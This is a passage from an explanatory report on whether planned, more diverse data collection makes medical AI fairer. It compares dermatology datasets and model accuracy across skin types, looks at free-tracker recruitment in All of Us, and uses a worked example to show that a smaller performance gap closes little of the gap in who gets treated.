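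The team trained a model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model sorted each image into one of four disease categories, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.25.

| Group | Test images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Type III | 303 | 0.72 |
| Type IV | 254 | 0.66 |
| Type V | 341 | 0.70 |
| Type VI | 88 | 0.73 |
| Female | 425 | 0.72 |
| Male | 561 | 0.68 |

Accuracy did not fall as skin got darker. But there were no results for types I and II, and the team did not compare its model with one trained on an existing archive, so the study can't show that a gap between light and dark skin has narrowed. It does show that a model trained on the right patients can work about equally well across the darker types, although its performance was still modest, with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 when the team combined the predictions for all of a patient's images.

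The model also checked for impetigo, a bacterial infection that can accompany other conditions. Detecting it matters because steroid creams, a common treatment for eczema, can help the bacteria spread. The model detected 79% of the images with impetigo, and about half of its alerts were false.

In each of two experiments, Gottfrois and colleagues varied the range of patients but kept the number of training images the same. Models trained on images from two of the three collection centres (Malawi and Tanzania counted as one) had an average balanced accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.68 for models trained on all three. A model trained only on patients over 16 scored 0.43, compared with 0.68 for one trained on all ages. The test sets included the centres and ages missing from the narrower training sets, so some loss of accuracy was inevitable. The results are still useful evidence for planned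 recruitment, because the extra accuracy came from including a wider range of patients rather than more data.

### Prospective but mostly light-skinned

Prospective studies can still enrol few patients with darker skin. In *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues enrolled 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic, with standardised photographs and biopsies for 81% of the lesions. Only 16.8% of the patients had skin types III to VI.

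| Dataset | Collection | Darker skin | Source of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | Past records | 32% of images are types V–VI | Biopsy |
| SCIN | Prospective, through advertisements | Under 1.5% in the three darkest of ten shades | Dermatologists viewing photographs |
| PASSION | Prospective, in African clinics | 44% of test images are types V–VI | Examination and follow-up |
| MIDAS | Prospective, in US clinics | 16.8% of patients are types III–VI | Biopsy for most lesions |

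The retrospective dataset has more dark skin than either prospective dataset from the United States because its creators searched for it. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* is prospective and balanced across all six skin types, but has only 64 patients.

On MIDAS, ModelDerm was more accurate for types III to VI (78%) than for types I and II (59%), the reverse of the result on DDI. The F1 scores were much closer, at 0.57 and 0.53. The gap in accuracy probably arose because the groups in MIDAS were not matched. ModelDerm recognised harmless lesions much more reliably than cancers, so its accuracy would be higher in any group with fewer cancers. A representative sample is right for estimating how often a model will be correct in a clinic, but a matched sample like DDI is better for testing whether skin tone itself affects the model.

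### Giving people the device

The same issues arise in larger cohorts such as All of Us, a US research programme that has enrolled volunteers since 2017 and aims to include groups that medical research has neglected. Borza, Chen and colleagues, in *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage*, distinguish two goals for such a cohort. Representativeness means having the same mix of people as the country, and coverage means having equal proportions from each demographic category. AI-READI's original racial targets were designed for coverage, which suits testing a model in small demographic groups.

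All of Us also collects data from Fitbit activity trackers in two ways that can be compared. Some participants shared data from a tracker they already owned, while others received one free. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* reports that the second group enrolled between February 2021 and September 2023.

*11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights* reports that a smaller share of the people given trackers were White and a larger share had household incomes under $35,000. Paying for the trackers therefore changed who was in the data. But participants with Fitbit data, as a group, were still less often Black or Hispanic than those in the programme's wider set of health records.

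Fewer of the people given trackers had a full year of data. They may have stopped wearing them sooner, but many had also joined less than a year before the October 2023 cut-off. Either way, a developer who required a full year of data would exclude a disproportionate number of the people the free trackers had brought in.

None of this shows whether a model trained on the broader group performs more equally across patient groups. A fair test would be to train one model on planned data and another on the same amount of routine data for the same task, then check both against a reference standard in the same patients. If the planned data had better labels as well as a better mix of people, a third model, trained on the routine patients with corrected labels, would help show which improvement mattered. AEquity's tests on X-rays compared different mixes of existing records, so they don't settle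 this either.

### From a better model to better care

There is much less evidence on whether patients' care became more equal, partly because researchers seldom measure it. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, found eight that reported a model's performance by group or took steps to reduce bias, and 105 that did not mention equity. *AI-Enhanced Predictive Analytics to Optimize Tele-Oncology Implementation in Rural Settings* cites an earlier review that found few studies examining whether patient groups benefited equally. These reviews cover narrow fields, but the trials of FDA-authorised devices described earlier rarely reported race or ethnicity either.

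Such trials would also have to be large. A trial with just enough patients to detect a 5-percentage-point improvement in the share who get the right treatment would need about four times as many to detect a 5-point difference in improvement between two equally large patient groups. A trial of planned data would have to compare clinics using a model trained on those data with clinics using a conventional model, and count missed diagnoses, delays and treatments in each patient group.

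A smaller performance gap can't replace that evidence, because a model is used at only one point in a patient's care. The patient has to get a scan before the model can read it, and someone has to treat whatever the model finds. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of medical imaging in the United States, cites studies in which patients from racial and ethnic minorities were less likely to receive imaging, including prostate MRI. It also cites a study in which non-White patients were less likely to complete the recommended follow-up after a scan incidentally showed a lung nodule.

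Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people with the same disease. In Group A, 90% get a scan, and 90% of those the model identifies get treatment. In Group B, the figures are 60% and 70%. The share of ill people who get treatment is

share scanned × sensitivity × share treated once identified.

| | Treated in A | Treated in B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80% in A and 60% in B | 65% | 25% | 40 |
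| Sensitivity 80% in both | 65% | 34% | 31 |
| Sensitivity 80% in A and 60% in B, equal scanning | 65% | 38% | 27 |
| Sensitivity 80% in both, equal scanning | 65% | 50% | 14 |

Closing the performance gap removes less than a quarter of the treatment gap, and improving performance equally in both groups can even widen it. If sensitivity rose from 60% to 80% in both groups, the share treated would rise by 16 percentage points in Group A but only 8 in Group B, because fewer people in Group B get scanned and treated.

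Much ill health also begins before anyone needs a scan. *American Life in Realtime* (2023), which introduces a registry of health data from phones and wearable devices, attributes 60–80% of the modifiable risk behind disparities in marginalised groups to conditions such as poor housing, food insecurity, racism and chronic stress. A more accurate model doesn't change these conditions. On this view, a health system with limited money might do more for equality by paying for transport to appointments than by collecting a better dataset.

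The argument is weaker where there is little care to distribute. Many African countries have fewer than one dermatologist per million people, according to Gottfrois and colleagues, so a phone-based model that works on local patients could improve access to diagnosis. The diagnosis would still need to lead to treatment that families can get.

The other reply is that people need accurate data to see unequal care. In the first row of the table, the hospital's records would contain 720 diagnosed patients from Group A and 360 from Group B, and a manager could easily conclude that the disease was twice as common in Group A. The records would also show that 90% of diagnosed patients in Group A and 70% in Group B got treatment, a gap of 20 points when the real gap is 40. A study that tested a random sample of both groups, including people who had never had a scan, would show that the disease was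 equally common and how many cases the hospital was missing. It would also give the manager a reason to spend on scanning first, since equal scanning would narrow the treatment gap slightly more than an equally accurate model would.
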